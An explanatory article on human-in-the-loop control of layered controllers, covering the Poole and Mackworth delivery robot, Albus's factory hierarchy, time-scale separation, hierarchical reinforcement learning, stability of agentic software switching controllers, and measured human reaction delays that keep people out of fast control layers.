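# Human-in-the-loop control of hierarchical intelligent systems: why people steer the slower, higher levels

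## Layered controllers and where the person comes in

In human-in-the-loop control of hierarchical intelligent systems, people direct machines that run on a stack of controllers. A controller is a device or program that turns sensor readings and instructions into commands. Each controller is a layer that takes commands from the layer above, sends commands to the layer below, and reports upward. The lower layers act fast and have a short planning horizon, which is the stretch of future a layer takes into account. The higher layers act slowly and have a longer horizon. Cars, aircraft, factory robots and software agents can all have this structure. People usually work near the top, where they choose a destination or a job and leave the movements to the machine.

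### A delivery robot

The computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth explain the idea with a small delivery robot in *Hierarchical Control*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023). The robot has wheels, moves at a constant speed and cannot stop. At each step it can go straight, or turn left or right along an arc of fixed radius, and that is all. It has a sensor for its own position and direction, and a single whisker that sticks out 30 degrees to the right of its heading and detects obstacles by touch. It has no map. Three layers run it:

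| Layer | Command from above | Memory | Command to the layer below | Report upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A list of named places | The places still to visit | Coordinates of the next place, and a limit of 200 steps | A printed line for each place |
| Middle | Coordinates and a step limit | The target and the steps remaining | Left, right or straight | Whether the robot has arrived |
| Bottom | Left, right or straight | (Poole and Mackworth leave this open) | Movement of the wheels | Position, direction, whisker on or off |

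The middle layer handles most of the control, using very simple rules. If the whisker is touching something, the layer steers left. If the whisker is clear and the target lies within 11 degrees of straight ahead, it goes straight. Otherwise it turns towards the target. Then it subtracts one from the number of steps remaining and starts again.

Poole and Mackworth's *agentTop.py* (2023), the program for the top layer, includes the data for one trip. The robot starts at (0, 0), facing north, and has to visit room o109, the storage room, o109 again and then room o103. The top layer looks up o109's coordinates, (100, 10), and passes them down. The target is to the right, so the middle layer steers right until the robot points at it, then straight. Two walls stand across the direct line, one about a fifth of the way along and one at seven tenths, and no layer has any record of either. When the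 robot's whisker touches the first wall, the middle layer steers left until the whisker is clear, then turns back towards the target. It repeats this each time the whisker touches the wall, until the robot gets round the end. The robot gets round the second wall in the same way. Once the robot is close enough to (100, 10), the middle layer reports arrival, and the top layer moves on to the storage room at (101, 51). In the textbook's simulation, the robot reaches all four stops.

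If the robot has not arrived after 200 steps, the middle layer stops and reports this. The limit is there because a leg can easily go wrong. Poole and Mackworth point out in the chapter's *Exercises* that a robot that travels only in arcs may circle a target forever without getting close enough to it. Their code also includes a "robot trap", an arrangement of walls that this controller cannot escape.

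The top layer then prints the result and goes on to the next place without trying again, looking for another route or asking anybody. A parcel for o109 would go on to storage, and whoever wrote the list would find out only by reading the printout. This is a teaching example, and Poole and Mackworth set the question of what happens at the timeout as an exercise. But a much larger system could have the same weakness, where the failure report reaches the layer where the person is and the program has no code there to handle it.

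### What each layer computes

Poole and Mackworth reduce a layer to three functions. S is the contents of the layer's memory, Pₗ is the information from the layer below, and Cₕ is the commands from the layer above. The layer outputs Cₗ, the commands for the layer below, and Pₕ, the information for the layer above.

- remember: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → S
- command: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → Cₗ
- tell: S × Pₗ × Cₕ → Pₕ

All three functions take the same inputs. "Remember" updates the memory, "command" selects a command for the layer below, and "tell" produces the report. Suppose the middle layer has 150 steps left when the whisker touches a wall. "Remember" keeps the target and changes 150 to 149, "command" returns left, and "tell" returns "not arrived".

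To each layer, everything below it works like a body that takes commands and sends back information. Poole and Mackworth call this a virtual body. It keeps each layer simple; the top layer, for example, never has to handle readings from the whisker sensors. It also means that a person at the top learns only what the "tell" functions pass up. In the delivery robot, that is one yes-or-no answer per stop, and the answer can mislead. If somebody moves the target while the robot is on its way, the middle layer drives the robot to the old position and reports that it has arrived, which is correct by its own test.

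### Why one chain of steps is too slow

The alternative to layers is a single chain, in which the robot perceives its surroundings, builds a full description of them, reasons about what to do, and then acts. Poole and Mackworth reject this mainly because it is too slow. In the lecture that accompanies the chapter, Poole and Mackworth (2023) explain that strategic reasoning takes longer than the time available to react to an obstacle. In a single chain, the whisker's signal could not affect the wheels until route planning had finished, and by then a robot that cannot stop would have hit the wall. In the layered version, the signal affects the steering at the next step without reaching the top layer.

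The argument depends on the two times, so it doesn't apply to every robot. One that moved slowly or had a very fast planner could work with a single chain. The required gap between layers differs from machine to machine and has to be worked out through control engineering.

Poole and Mackworth also doubt that a perception system can produce one description of the world that suits every purpose, because what is worth describing depends on the task. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a more practical objection in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985). He noted that builders of a chain need a working version of every link before the robot can run at all, and that changing one link tends to force changes in its neighbours.

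### The textbook claim

Near the end of the book, in *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*, Poole and Mackworth write that intelligent systems are often hierarchies of controllers. The lower levels operate very quickly, on short time horizons. The higher levels operate slowly, on longer horizons and more symbolic data (room names, for example, where the middle layer has coordinates). "Human interaction with hierarchically structured systems," they write, "typically occurs at the higher levels." In their example, a driver cannot meaningfully modify a car's anti-lock brakes in real time, but can give directions or navigation preferences. Such a preference, for instance to avoid motorways even if the trip takes ten minutes longer, ranks the outcomes and leaves the actions to the machine.

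The claim is false without the word "typically", which Poole and Mackworth leave out of their slides for the same chapter, *The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). For example, Albus, Lumia and McCain, in *Hierarchical Control of Intelligent Machines Applied to Space Station Telerobots*, designed a six-level controller for a satellite-servicing robot, with an operator interface at every level. A person with a joystick, a keyboard or a voice link could step in at any moment to watch, add information or take control. The person could also share a task with the robot, for example by pointing a camera while the robot carried it through space. The delivery robot can also be controlled below its top layer. A comment in *agentTop.py* shows how to send coordinates straight to the middle layer, and includes the question of whether the reader can make the robot crash.

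So engineers can open the lower layers to people. But we can't tell from a design on paper how well people would do there, and even Albus and colleagues expected planners on the ground to prepare most of the top-level mission plans in advance.

The textbook claim combines three ideas that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that a machine's lower layers are fast and short-sighted and its higher layers slow and symbolic, which anyone can check by taking a machine apart. The second is that people are too slow for some of the lower layers' work (or, as Poole and Mackworth add about drivers, too distracted), which only measurements of people can settle. The third is a suggestion that designers put the person at the top. Poole and Mackworth phrase it as an observation, but it appears in a section on how to build human-centred systems, and most readers will probably take it as advice.

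The advice does not follow from the description and the human limits alone. A driver who is bad at pulsing the brakes may also be bad at choosing routes, or may not know what a chosen preference will make the lower layers do. Poole and Mackworth leave the question open, asking students in one exercise for three reasons why owners of autonomous cars should be able to select their vehicles' preferences and three reasons why they should not.

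### In the loop, on the loop, supervising

In the broad sense of "human in the loop", a person and a machine jointly control something. Poole and Mackworth use the term this way for the combination of a human decision-maker and the semi-autonomous agents that assist them. In the narrow sense, a system has a human in the loop only if it waits for a person's approval before it acts. The delivery robot has a human in the loop only in the broad sense, because a person can write its list of places but the robot drives off as soon as it has the list.

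"Human on the loop" describes a system that acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Natural human role in supervising complex control systems* (2009) presents "Man On The Loop" as a new term for supervision without micromanagement.

Supervisory control is the older term. A person sets goals for automatic controllers, monitors them, and intervenes from time to time. The intervals can be long. Someone who sets a home thermostat in October and next adjusts it in January is still supervising it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) also uses the thermostat as an example, in an account of how automatic control came into industrial plants. Modern readers could misread that account, because an operator there becomes part of the control loop by switching to manual, so being in the loop means controlling the valve by hand. This is nearly the opposite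 of the textbook's usage, in which the person in the loop can be several layers away from any valve.

### Setting a target and overriding a layer

A higher layer can influence a lower one in two ways, which require very different things of a person. The first is to set a target. Engineers call the target a setpoint if it is a value for the lower layer to hold, such as a speed or a temperature, and a subgoal if it is an intermediate result for the lower layer to reach, such as the coordinates of o109. In both cases the lower layer keeps doing its own job, and in the delivery robot the rule about the whisker applies whatever the target is.

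A higher layer can also override a lower one, and Brooks built his whole design on this. His lowest layer avoids contact with objects. The next makes the robot wander, the third sends it toward distant places that look reachable, and another builds maps and plans routes. Each new layer can read the data inside the layers beneath it and substitute its own, which suppresses the normal flow. The lower layer keeps running and receives no signal that its output has been replaced. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture. In *References and Further Reading*, Poole and Mackworth list it among the foundations of their own account, although their delivery robot works by setting targets.

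Without its top layer, the delivery robot has no target and nothing to do. By contrast, if the upper layers of Brooks's robot don't produce a result in time, the lower ones still produce sensible, though less capable, behaviour.

Brooks wanted robots that could operate without human intervention, so his design had no place for a person. But drivers often override layers. A driver who sets the cruise control to 100 km/h gives it a setpoint. If the driver then presses the accelerator to overtake, this overrides the cruise control until the driver releases the pedal and the car slows back to 100. Overriding a layer demands quicker reactions than setting its target, because the person has to keep up with whatever the layer was handling for as long as the override lasts. An override can also remove a protection. In the delivery robot, a person who replaced the middle layer's steering commands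 would also lose the whisker rule.

### Where the idea came from

The economist Herbert Simon gave the general argument for hierarchy in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962). He used the word to mean parts nested within parts, where nobody needs to give orders. He argued that many of these systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts affect each other only weakly. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on his work, quotes the two consequences: in the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. This is useful to an engineer because, in the delivery robot for example, the top layer can ignore every bump along the way. Its list depends only on whether the robot arrived.

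James Albus and others at the US National Bureau of Standards arranged the layers of a controller as a chain of command. *Hierarchical Control for Robots in an Automated Factory* (Albus, Barbera and colleagues, 1983) describes a factory system in which each computing module has a single superior. The top module plans furthest ahead. Each level breaks its goal into a sequence of subgoals for the level below, and reports come back up.

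Research on the human operator's role came from a different field, the remote control of undersea machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator's work changes with the degree of automation, with particular attention to supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan also worked with T. L. Brooks (a different Brooks) on a robot arm called SUPERMAN. An operator could teach it to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm turned it again. Once the arm had been taught, the operator could start the whole routine with one button, or take back control at any time by pulling on the control stick.

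In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan gave the operator the high-level functions that dealt with the unpredictable parts of a task, and gave the machine the well-defined subtasks. They divided the work by predictability, whereas Poole and Mackworth's textbook divides it by speed. Both rules assign a rusted nut to the person, because it is unpredictable and leaves time to think. The rules conflict when a child runs into the road. Brooks and Sheridan's rule assigns the response to the person because the event is unpredictable, but the textbook's reasoning assigns it to the machine because the event is over in a second or two.

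## How the layers divide time

The textbook assigns work by speed, so its argument requires figures for how fast each layer runs and how much faster it must be than the one above. Control engineers have rules for both, and for some simple machines they can also calculate what goes wrong when two layers run at nearly the same speed.

### Three layers and one small robot

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a stack of three layers found in robots, aircraft and many other machines. The decision-making layer is the slowest and chooses what to do, such as which places to visit. The trajectory-planning layer turns that choice into a path and revises it at a moderate rate. The feedback-control layer is the fastest, and it measures how far the machine has strayed from the path and corrects the error. On many robots it runs more than a thousand times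 a second, so it needs a rule simple enough to compute each correction in less than a millisecond.

Their example is a wheeled robot in a square room that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. The robot drives the way it faces and can turn, but it can't slide sideways. It has to visit a circle of radius 0.1 in the middle of the room (X₁) and then the top right-hand corner (X₂). Matni and colleagues write this job in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events:

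φ = F(X₁ ∧ F X₂)

F means "eventually" and ∧ means "and", so the robot must be in the circle at some time and in the corner at some later time. The formula sets no deadline. It also lets the robot pass through the corner on its way to the circle, as long as it returns to the corner afterwards, which might surprise someone thinking of the job in ordinary words.

It would be very hard to compute a single controller that satisfied the formula, obeyed the physics and kept the robot inside the room. Matni and colleagues split the problem into three parts, and each split removes a requirement that two descriptions of the robot agree exactly.

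The decision layer represents the room as a 14 by 14 grid, where the robot can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The layer searches for a sequence of squares that satisfies the formula, on the assumption that the real robot can follow any sequence it finds. The grid loses some accuracy because squares can't exactly fill the circular central region. The region is therefore smaller on the grid than in the room, and the search may rule out routes that would have worked. The search also takes a lot of computation, so the decision layer replans rarely, and the faster layers handle unexpected disturbances in the meantime.

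The planning layer takes the centre of each square as a waypoint and looks for a smooth path that passes within half a square's width of each waypoint in turn. It typically uses model predictive control: it plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first one, measures where the robot is and plans again. It models the robot as a point that can move in any direction, which makes the calculation quick. But because the model has no heading, the planner can produce a path that the wheels can't follow exactly, so it has to leave a margin. Matni and colleagues assume that the robot strays by no more than 0.05 in either direction, and they keep the path that far from the edges of the room. This alone puts almost a tenth of the floor out of bounds, since 0.95 squared is about 0.90.

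The feedback layer then follows the path as well as it can. In this version it has no rule about the edges of the room, because the planner has already accounted for them. If the robot strays by 0.08 instead of 0.05, it can leave the room even though every layer does what its designer specified. Matni and colleagues acknowledge that these tracking controllers usually come without a guaranteed limit on the error, although newer methods can supply one. They also acknowledge that choosing the simplifications is still partly an art, and that engineers have no quantitative method for deciding how many layers a machine should have.

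### Treating the fast layer as settled

The planner can ignore the wheels only if the feedback layer finishes its corrections quickly enough. This is time-scale separation: a lower layer has to settle much faster than the layer above changes its commands. Singular perturbation theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with it, starts from two equations:

- slow: dx/dt = f(x, z)
- fast: ε dz/dt = g(x, z)

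Here x is a slow variable, such as the robot's distance from a wall, and z is a fast one, such as the error in its speed. The small number ε is roughly the settling time of the fast part divided by that of the slow part. The smaller ε is, the faster z changes whenever g is not zero.

Setting ε to zero simplifies the model. The fast equation becomes g(x, z) = 0, which no longer contains a time derivative. Solving it gives a settled value of z for each value of x, written z = h(x). Substituting this into the slow equation gives dx/dt = f(x, h(x)), which describes the slow layer by itself, so a designer can plan with x alone. This step is valid only if z settles at h(x) when x is held constant, so it fails for a lower layer that oscillates forever, however fast that layer runs.

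Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall x metres away. Its upper layer limits the approach speed to α times the distance. If α is 1 per second, the robot may travel at 1 metre per second when it is a metre away, and at half that speed when it is half a metre away. Its lower layer brings the wheels to the permitted speed, and the excess speed z shrinks at a rate λ:

- slow: dx/dt = −αx − z
- fast: dz/dt = −λz

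ε is α/λ when time is measured on the slow layer's clock. If we treat the fast part as settled, z is zero and the robot approaches the wall without ever touching it, so every robot of this type is safe under this assumption.

The full equations are less reassuring. The robot stays clear of the wall only if λ is greater than α and the starting distance is at least z₀/(λ − α), where z₀ is the initial excess speed. This is a one-dimensional case of a theorem that Matni and colleagues give for robots in general. For a robot that starts 1 metre away and 0.5 metres per second too fast, with α at 1 per second, the arithmetic comes out as follows:

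| Lower layer's rate λ (per second) | Starting distance needed | What happens from 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 metres | The robot stays clear |
| 2 | 0.5 metres | The robot stays clear |
| 1.2 | 2.5 metres | It touches the wall after about 2.6 seconds |
| 1 or less | No distance is enough | It touches the wall |

With λ at 1.2, the robot arrives at about 2 centimetres per second, so this collision would be gentle. A small error matters more for a drone at the edge of a no-fly zone or a robot at the top of a staircase. The theorem also assumes that the error shrinks at the stated rate, which someone has to establish for the real motors and floor.

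### What happens between two plans

The equations above let both layers run continuously, but a planner usually works in steps. In the version that Matni and colleagues use for robots, the slow layer calculates a new state and a new command every τ seconds. The fast layer runs continuously between these updates, with the planner's command held constant.

A plan can respect a limit at every update and still break it between updates, however well the lower layer follows the plan. For example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a planner that updates ten times a second, covers 20 centimetres between updates. Matni and colleagues address this problem by enforcing the limit in both layers.

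One test of this used ANYmal, a four-legged robot that had to walk across stepping stones. With the limit on foot placement in both the planner and the fast controller, the robot did not miss a stone in 140 steps. It failed five times with the limit only in the fast controller and six times with the limit only in the planner. The numbers are small, but they fit the explanation that the planner has a longer horizon and a simplified model of the legs, while the fast controller has the full model and almost no horizon.

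### How far apart the layers should be

Nested control loops should usually differ by a factor of ten in bandwidth, which measures how rapid a change a loop can follow. In a report on designing with the Real-time Control System, the architecture that grew out of Albus and Barbera's factory work, NIST (the US standards institute that succeeded the National Bureau of Standards) calls this "a widely accepted rule of thumb" for smooth motion and stability. The robot at the wall needed half a metre of clearance when its lower layer was twice as fast as the upper one, and about 6 centimetres when it was ten times as fast.

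NIST uses a second factor of ten, this one to keep the design simple enough for people to understand. It limits each layer to about one order of magnitude in planning horizon and map resolution, so that no planner has to work out more than about ten steps. NIST warns against taking the number strictly, especially in the higher layers, where a step may end with an event and last a very long time. An upper layer that exceeds this limit may be hard to program or explain, but it won't necessarily make the machine shake.

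Albus (1994), in *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design*, shows the whole range in a machining plant:

| Layer | What it decides | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | How to sort orders into batches | Days |
| Cell | Which workstation gets which batch | Several hours |
| Workstation | Which machine does what to the parts | Several minutes |
| Equipment task | The order of one machine's movements | About a minute |
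| Elemental move | A safe path for one movement, such as drilling a hole | A few seconds |
| Primitive | Acceleration and braking along that path | 300 milliseconds |
| Servo | Force or power for each motor, every 3 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds |

Albus describes the figures as representative, and those in the table do not increase by a constant factor, but the principle behind them is more regular. Each layer makes a plan of about ten steps, and the layer beneath expands the first one or two into its own plan, with about ten times the detail and a tenth of the span. If the factor were exactly ten throughout, going up six layers from 30 milliseconds would give 30,000 seconds, or 8 hours and 20 minutes. That is about one working day, which fits the daily plan at the top of Albus's timing diagram.

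Every layer plans all the time, at its own pace. Albus suggests that a layer may replan as often as once every tenth of its horizon, so a layer that plans an hour ahead could make a new plan every six minutes. This would be too slow if a tool broke, so each layer also checks for emergencies every time it samples its sensors. If it finds one, it starts a recovery routine its designers prepared in advance, which keeps the machine going until the planners have a new plan. From the elemental-move layer upwards, commands come at irregular intervals, because one movement has to finish before the next can start.

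So the cell layer is "slow" in two ways. It mostly waits for events instead of running on a clock, and it tolerates delay. When a batch finishes early, a prompt new command is useful, but one that comes ten seconds late causes no failure. The servo layer runs on a clock and must fit everything it does into 3 milliseconds.

### When the machine learns its own layers

Engineers choose the rates in Albus's plant. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a program learns at least part of the hierarchy by trial and error. The program has two policies, which are rules for choosing what to do next. The higher policy sets a subgoal, and the lower one has a fixed number of steps to reach it before the next subgoal arrives. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of the task as L = T × K, where T is the number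 of subgoals and K is the number of steps for each. For example, a robot's task with 20 subgoals of 50 steps each is 1,000 steps long.

The higher policy has a longer horizon because it decides less often. Learning programs usually discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.99, a reward loses 1 per cent of its weight for every decision that comes before it. The weights 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … sum to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the policy has an effective horizon of about 100 decisions. That is 100 steps for a lower policy that decides at every step, and 5,000 steps for a higher policy that decides every 50 steps. Without layers, a policy that decides at every step would need a discount of 0.9998 to look as far ahead.

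The horizon is also a rule of thumb rather than a sharp cutoff, because a reward 100 decisions away still has about 37 per cent of its weight. The longer view leaves the higher policy with fewer examples to learn from, since it makes only 20,000 decisions in a million steps of practice, or one every 50 steps.

Singh and colleagues set out to solve two problems with such hierarchies. The first is that the higher policy learns while the lower one is still changing. Suppose that early in training the higher policy sets a subgoal on the far side of a doorway, and the lower policy, which can barely steer, hits the door frame. The higher policy learns to avoid doorways. A few thousand attempts later, the lower policy can drive through any doorway, but the stored records of the early failures still discourage the higher policy from choosing one. The learning itself lacks time-scale separation, because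 the higher policy learns from the lower one's behavior before that behavior has settled.

The other problem is that the higher policy may set subgoals the lower one can't reach. The grid planner in Matni and colleagues' example can also do this, because it assumes the robot can follow any sequence of squares. Engineers handle this with margins they work out in advance. A learning system has no fixed margin, because the lower policy's abilities change from day to day.

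Singh and colleagues' method, DIPPER, trains the higher policy on pairs of recorded attempts, with a label marking the better attempt in each pair. In their experiments, a program rather than a person produces the labels, by counting how often each attempt came close to the final goal. A label stays the same after the lower policy improves, which removes one source of instability. Some instability remains because the positions in each recording still depend on how good the lower policy was when the recording was made.

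To discourage unreachable subgoals, DIPPER penalises the gap between the current lower policy's performance on a subgoal and that of the best possible lower policy. This penalises subgoals that the lower policy has not yet mastered. If no policy could reach a subgoal, there is no gap, so the penalty by itself does not discourage it.

In simulation, DIPPER outperformed the other methods at picking up and placing an object, pushing, and a set of kitchen tasks, but three older methods beat it in an easier maze. A version without the penalty did worse than the full method. DIPPER's subgoals were also closer to the positions that the lower policy then reached. However, a higher policy can score well on that measure by setting trivial subgoals, and Singh and colleagues found that too strong a penalty caused this. The success rates matter more, and in pushing and in pick-and-place even the best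 method failed more often than it succeeded.

### Software with authority over the upper layers

In all these machines, the designer decides what each layer may change. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider what happens when AI software can change more than that during operation. They distinguish autonomy from agency. A thermostat is autonomous because it works without help, but its rule is fixed. Software has agency if it has authority at runtime over what determines its rule.

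They describe five degrees of this authority. At the first, everything is fixed. At the second, the software may adjust the controller's parameters; at the third, choose among ready-made controllers and tools; at the fourth, rearrange how the parts of the system connect; and at the fifth, revise the goals. Each degree includes the ones before it. Each can also add delay, because reasoning, looking things up and calling tools take time. From the third degree on, the software can also switch abruptly from one arrangement to another.

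Switching between controllers can increase a system's error even when each controller would bring the system to rest on its own. In Eslami and Yu's simulation of a small system with two such controllers, a measure of the remaining error can grow by a factor of up to 2.2 right after a switch, and between switches it shrinks at a rate of 0.609 per second. Shrinking by a factor of 2.2 takes ln 2.2 / 0.609, or 1.30 seconds. If the software waits longer than this on average between switches, the error dies away. If it switches much more often, each new controller starts before the last one has offset the increase, and the error grows.

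Delay makes the required wait longer. Their condition is:

wait > ln ν / (γ − βτ)

Here ν is the jump of 2.2, γ is the rate of 0.609, τ is the total delay, and β measures how much the delay harms stability, estimated at 2.5 in this simulation. A delay of a tenth of a second raises the required wait from 1.3 to 2.2 seconds. At two tenths the wait is 7.2 seconds, and at about a quarter of a second the formula can't guarantee stability at any rate of switching. Adjusting parameters and revising goals also use up part of γ, so Eslami and Yu call it a stability budget. If separate programs control the different items, none of them can check the budget alone.

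The evidence for the exact threshold is thin. Eslami and Yu's text puts the simulated boundary at about 1.2 seconds, but the caption of their stability map puts it at about 1.35. Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for stability, so every wait longer than 1.30 seconds should be safe. A boundary at 1.2 seconds is consistent with that, but one at 1.35 would mean that some of those waits are unsafe and that one of the estimated constants is inaccurate. Their combined test can't show which change caused the instability, because the unstable case has faster adjustment, faster switching and a longer delay than the stable one.

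The formula is also very conservative for layered machines, because it adds up all the delays as if they affected a single loop. If a planner takes three seconds to revise a goal, the feedback layer keeps correcting the wheels toward the old goal in the meantime. Software loses this benefit of separate layers only when it has the authority to replace the fast controller itself. A person who changes a destination every few minutes uses hardly any of the budget, while a program that reconsiders the destination, the planner and the controller several times a second could use all of it.

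The model includes people as a source of instructions. Eslami and Yu give it a term for the ambiguity of those instructions, but set the term to zero and leave it for later work.

### Layers that divide something other than time

Albus writes in *The NIST Real-time Control System (RCS) An Applications Survey* that the layers differ mainly in the bandwidth of their control loops. Within a layer, his factory is also divided by location. A cell contains several workstations, each with its own machines. The workstations have the same planning horizon and are separate because they are in different places.

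The division by place can also change while the speeds stay the same. NIST engineers reassigned a mobile cart from one work cell to another as it carried trays of parts between them. Its wheels needed the same quick corrections whichever cell controlled it. Similarly, control systems in general often have several kinds of hierarchy at once, including administrative ones, according to lecture notes from the University of Auckland.

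A system may have a higher and a lower level without any time-scale separation between them. In *Agent Design Space*, another section of the textbook, Poole and Mackworth describe a program that arranges a custom holiday. It has to settle the flights and the place to stay first, because the dinners and events depend on them. Booking a table is no faster than booking a flight, and neither has to happen within milliseconds.

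In the same section, Poole and Mackworth say that the module that keeps a robot stable may have an infinite horizon, while a module that plans the next few hours has a finite one. Here "horizon" means how long the module's job lasts, and a legged robot has to keep balancing indefinitely. In Albus's table, a horizon is how far ahead a layer computes the effects of its commands. A balance controller can run indefinitely while computing those effects only a fraction of a second ahead, so the example is consistent with lower layers having shorter horizons in Albus's sense.

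These cases show that speed is a limited guide to where to put a person. In the machining plant, speed is a reason to keep people out of the servo layer of every workstation, where commands go out every 3 milliseconds, but it doesn't help in choosing which workstation a person should watch. In the holiday program, speed is no reason to keep the traveller at the top. Someone who cares little about flights but a lot about food could leave the flights to the program and choose every restaurant personally.

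## Why people cannot run the fast layers

Speed doesn't tell a traveller which bookings to make in person, but it does rule people out of some layers. The argument has three premises:

1. Some layers have to correct an error within a fraction of a second, before it grows out of reach.
2. People take longer than that to respond.
3. A late correction can leave a larger error than no correction at all.

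A person who takes over a fast layer makes it work worse because their late corrections do harm. Designers therefore have a reason not to hand over the controls just in case the person can help.

### How quickly errors grow

The time a layer has to respond depends on how quickly an error grows when nothing corrects it. Albus's servo layer sends a command every 3 milliseconds, but it may not need to respond that fast, because engineers can run a loop faster than the machine requires.

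In some machines, an error grows faster as it gets larger. The further a balancing robot leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. If its weight sits h metres above its feet, the lean grows at a rate of about √(9.8/h) per second once the robot is falling. The lean doubles every 0.22 seconds if the weight is 1 metre up, and every 0.07 seconds if it is 10 centimetres up. This is why a pencil is harder to balance on a fingertip than a broom.

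Vehicles can behave this way too. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a review of research on how people control aircraft, gives the examples of an aircraft with unstable pitch and an oversteering car above its critical speed.

Other errors stay constant. A wheeled robot that stops half a metre short of its target will still be half a metre short ten minutes later, so a person can take as long as they like to move it.

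### The delay limit

The simplest case has one error, x, that grows at rate a. A person sees it and corrects in proportion to its size, but each correction takes effect after a delay of T seconds. The strength of the correction is k:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

Without correction, the error doubles every ln 2/a seconds, or about 0.69/a. With no delay, any k greater than a would bring it to zero. With a delay, k can also be too large. The person then responds strongly to an error that has since changed, so they overshoot and the error swings from side to side.

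To find the largest k that works, look for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks, x = cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation and matching the cosine and sine terms gives:

- a = k cos(ωT)
- ω = k sin(ωT)

Dividing the second line by the first gives tan(ωT) = ω/a. If we write θ for ωT, this becomes:

tan θ/θ = 1/(aT)

For angles between zero and a right angle, tan θ is greater than θ, so the left side is greater than 1. The equation therefore has a solution only if aT is less than 1, and then any k between a and a/cos θ brings the error to zero. As aT approaches 1, θ approaches zero and this range shrinks to nothing. Once aT reaches 1, any correction strong enough to stop the error from growing will overshoot.

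For a delay of 0.2 seconds, the results are:

| Growth rate a (per second) | Time for the error to double | Strengths k that work (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 seconds | 2 to 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.17 seconds | 4 to 5.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.15 seconds | 4.5 to 5.3 |
| 5 or more | 0.14 seconds or less | None |

The practical limit lies somewhere below the theoretical one, because control gets difficult before it becomes impossible. At a growth rate of 4.5, the person has to keep the strength of their corrections within about 8 per cent of 4.9, and people aren't that consistent. *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking*, a later study of manual control, notes that a human operator adds a substantial and variable delay, and that people also change how they respond as they trade performance against mental effort.

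The formula covers only errors of this simple kind. A falling robot also has momentum, so its exact limit is different.

### How late people respond

McRuer and Krendel describe experiments in which a professional instructor pilot watched an error on a screen and tried to keep it at zero with a small, stiff stick. The error varied irregularly, so he could not learn the pattern. The experimenters changed what the stick did and compared the recordings of the error and of the pilot's response:

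| What the pilot controlled | Delay |
|---|---|
| An error that grew by itself at 2 per second | 0.07 seconds |
| The speed of the output | 0.14 seconds |
| The speed of the output, with a lag of a third of a second | 0.16 seconds |
| An error that grew by itself at 1.5 per second, with the same lag | 0.20 seconds |
| The acceleration of the output | 0.43 seconds |

In the first two cases, his response was roughly the error, scaled and shifted by the delay, as the equation above assumes. These delays come from one pilot, and McRuer and Krendel estimated them by sliding one trace over another until they matched. Fitting a curve to measurements across a range of frequencies, which is a more careful method, gave 0.13 seconds for an error that grows at 2 per second, 0.18 for speed control and 0.33 for acceleration control.

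A delay of 0.2 seconds is therefore a reasonable round figure, though a person stabilizing a growing error may have a shorter one. If the delay is 0.13 seconds, the limit on the error's doubling time falls from 0.14 seconds to 0.09. But the data come from trained, highly motivated men who gave the task their full attention. A freely moving stick adds about 0.1 seconds compared with a stiff one, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere needs much longer to resume control.

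Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, tested this limit by having people stabilize an error of this simple kind and increasing its growth rate until the person lost control. The growth rate at that point depended mainly on the person's delay, as the formula implies. The link is close enough that, according to McRuer and Krendel, several laboratories used the task to look for changes in delay due to alcohol, fatigue, heat or long bed rest.

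### When a correction does harm

Pilots adapt to the machine. McRuer and Krendel summarize the result in the crossover model, where pilot and machine together move the output at a speed proportional to the error a moment ago:

speed of output at time t = ω_c × error at time t − τ

Here τ is the delay, and ω_c, the crossover frequency, measures how strongly the pilot responds. If ω_c multiplied by τ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, the corrections produce a growing oscillation. For speed control, the fitted ω_c was 4.75 per second and the fitted τ was 0.18 seconds, giving a product of 0.86, well below the limit.

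Even a stable pilot can increase the error, though. Suppose that the target swings from side to side at ω radians per second. According to the model, the size of the error, as a multiple of what it would be if the pilot left the stick alone, is:

ω/√(ω² + ω_c² − 2ω·ω_c·sin(ωτ))

With the fitted values, a swing that takes ten seconds leaves an error of 0.13, so the pilot removes most of it. At about 1.7 seconds per swing, the pilot might as well do nothing. At one second per swing, the error is 2.2 times as large as it would be with no pilot at all, because each correction arrives when the target is already on its way back. (People can learn a perfectly regular swing and do better than this. The formula describes a pilot who only reacts.)

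McRuer and Krendel reach a similar result for irregular movements. If too much of the movement is fast, a stronger response increases the average error, and in theory the best response is none. In practice, pilots respond much less strongly when the movement becomes too fast. But the pilot of an unstable machine can't stop responding completely, because the machine would then diverge by itself.

### What prediction changes

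The limit of aT below 1 applies to a person who reacts only to what they see. A person who knows the machine well can use what they see and the commands they have already given to predict what the error will be when the next command takes effect, and correct that error instead. If the prediction were perfect, the delay would no longer cause overshooting.

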